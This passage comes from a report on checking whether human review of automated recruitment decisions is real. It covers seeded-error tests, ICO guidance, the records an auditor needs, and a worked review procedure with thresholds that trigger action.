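Finally, the employer should compare overrides across groups of candidates. Suppose the software recommends rejecting 400 men and 400 women, and reviewers overturn the recommendation for 40 of the men and 20 of the women. A gap of that size is unlikely to be chance, but it may still be justified if the software wrongly recommended rejecting more men. To check whether reviewers treat men and women differently, the employer can send the same seeded file to different reviewers under a man's name and a woman's name. With only 40 men and 40 women, the same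 rates would produce four overrides for men and two for women, a difference that could easily be chance. Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment* (2026) reports that the ICO expects monthly bias reviews, but a small employer will have to combine many months of data to tell a real gap from chance.

### What the ICO asks for, and what outsiders can check

The ICO's *Human review*, part of its guidance on auditing AI, expects organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload, adequate training and enough independence to influence senior decisions. Organisations should log each override with the reasons, and have a way to re-review decisions if there is "one rogue human reviewer". They should write a test plan that sets out the sample size, target accuracy and tolerable error rate, and report the results to senior management. If an outside firm does the reviewing,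 the organisation should check that the firm reviews decisions at the right stage and as instructed.

The ICO's optional suggestions include a fallback, such as manual processing, for when reviewers find a fault that casts doubt on the system's competence. They also include "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information. The wording is hard to follow, but the idea seems close to seeded cases.

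The ICO gives no figure for a manageable caseload or a tolerable error rate, so an employer could tick every item on a checklist and still have reviewers who miss most errors. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, see this as the general weakness of checklists. Testing whether overseers catch errors gives better evidence, but it takes money and expertise that small businesses often lack. They suggest starting with a checklist and running a proper test if the results are unclear. They also warn that, without concrete standards, an organisation can justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible one. An employer can guard against this by writing down, before each test, which result would count as failure.

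Anyone outside the company who wants to check a claim of human review needs records made at the time.

| Record | What it lets an outsider check |
|---|---|
| Times at which the reviewer opened each document and decided | Whether anyone read the file before the decision took effect |
| Reviewer's view before seeing the score | Whether the reviewer formed an independent judgement |
| Reasons for approvals as well as overrides | Whether the reviewer considered facts about this person |
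| What happened after each override | Whether the reviewer had real power |
| Software version, cut-off and weights on that date | What the reviewer was checking |
| Caseloads, targets and training | Whether careful review was possible |
| Test results, including failures, and what changed afterwards | Whether the employer knew that its review was weak |

A court hearing one worker's case mainly needs the records of that worker's file. In the Uber case, Xinhua reports, low customer ratings could lead to an automatic suspension. Time stamps would show that nobody had opened a file between the rating and the suspension. A regulator or union looking for a pattern needs totals, which an employer can supply without naming individual reviewers. In *Automated Recruitment* (2026), Privacy Track, which runs a privacy management platform, expects the EU regulators' 2027 action to test for real human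 review, whatever employers call their tools.

### A procedure for reviewing rejected applicants

Suppose Ruth, an HR officer who does not report to the payroll department, reviews the 300 applicants whom the software recommends rejecting for the payroll job. The employer mixes in 70 applicants recommended for interview so that she does not know the recommendation before opening a file. It also adds ten seeded errors and 20 clean cases, all recommended for rejection. At six minutes each, the 400 files take 40 hours, or four hours a day for ten working days.

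Each file holds the items described earlier, including the covering letter, and the software hides its own output until Ruth has recorded a view.

| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Read the application against the job's requirements | 3 |
| Record a provisional view and one fact that supports it | 1 |
| See the recommendation, inputs, weights and cut-off, and compare them with the application | 1½ |
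| Choose to reject, interview or hold, and give the reason | ½ |

Ruth can hold up to 20 files for a phone call or an email, with 15 minutes for each. No rejection goes out until she has confirmed it and the employer has scored the test files. Only the head of HR can reverse her decision to give an applicant an interview, and must do so in writing. If she finds the same fault in three files, she can stop every pending rejection that depends on it. The employer does not consider how often she overrules the software when appraising her work.

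A colleague then reads 60 of the files, 40 of them rejections Ruth approved, without seeing the score or her decisions. Including the held files, the procedure takes about 51 hours, or roughly ten minutes for each recommended rejection.

The employer decides in advance what will trigger a change. No study supports these exact thresholds, and an employer with different risks might choose others.

| Result | Change |
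|---|---|
| Ruth catches two or fewer of the ten seeded errors | The employer holds the rejections and a colleague rereads them |
| She catches fewer than 25 of 50 over five rounds | The employer tests her without the score, then changes the screen, her training or her caseload |
| She overrules more than ten of 100 clean cases over five rounds | The employer writes clearer criteria for overrides |
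| The colleague would interview five or more of the 40 people she rejected | A third person reads those files, and the employer reopens the round if that person mostly agrees with the colleague |
| She decides more than one file in ten in under a minute without naming a missing requirement | The employer reduces her daily caseload |
| A manager drops an applicant she rescued without an interview | The head of HR reinstates the applicant or gives written reasons |
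| Five justified overrides have the same cause | The employer suspends the rule responsible and rereads every rejection it affected |

A reviewer who normally catches 60% of errors would catch two or fewer out of ten only about once in 80 rounds, so that alarm should rarely be false. The payroll software's deduction for career gaps would probably trigger the last rule in the table. The employer would then reread the files of everyone the deduction had put below the cut-off, including people rejected in earlier rounds.
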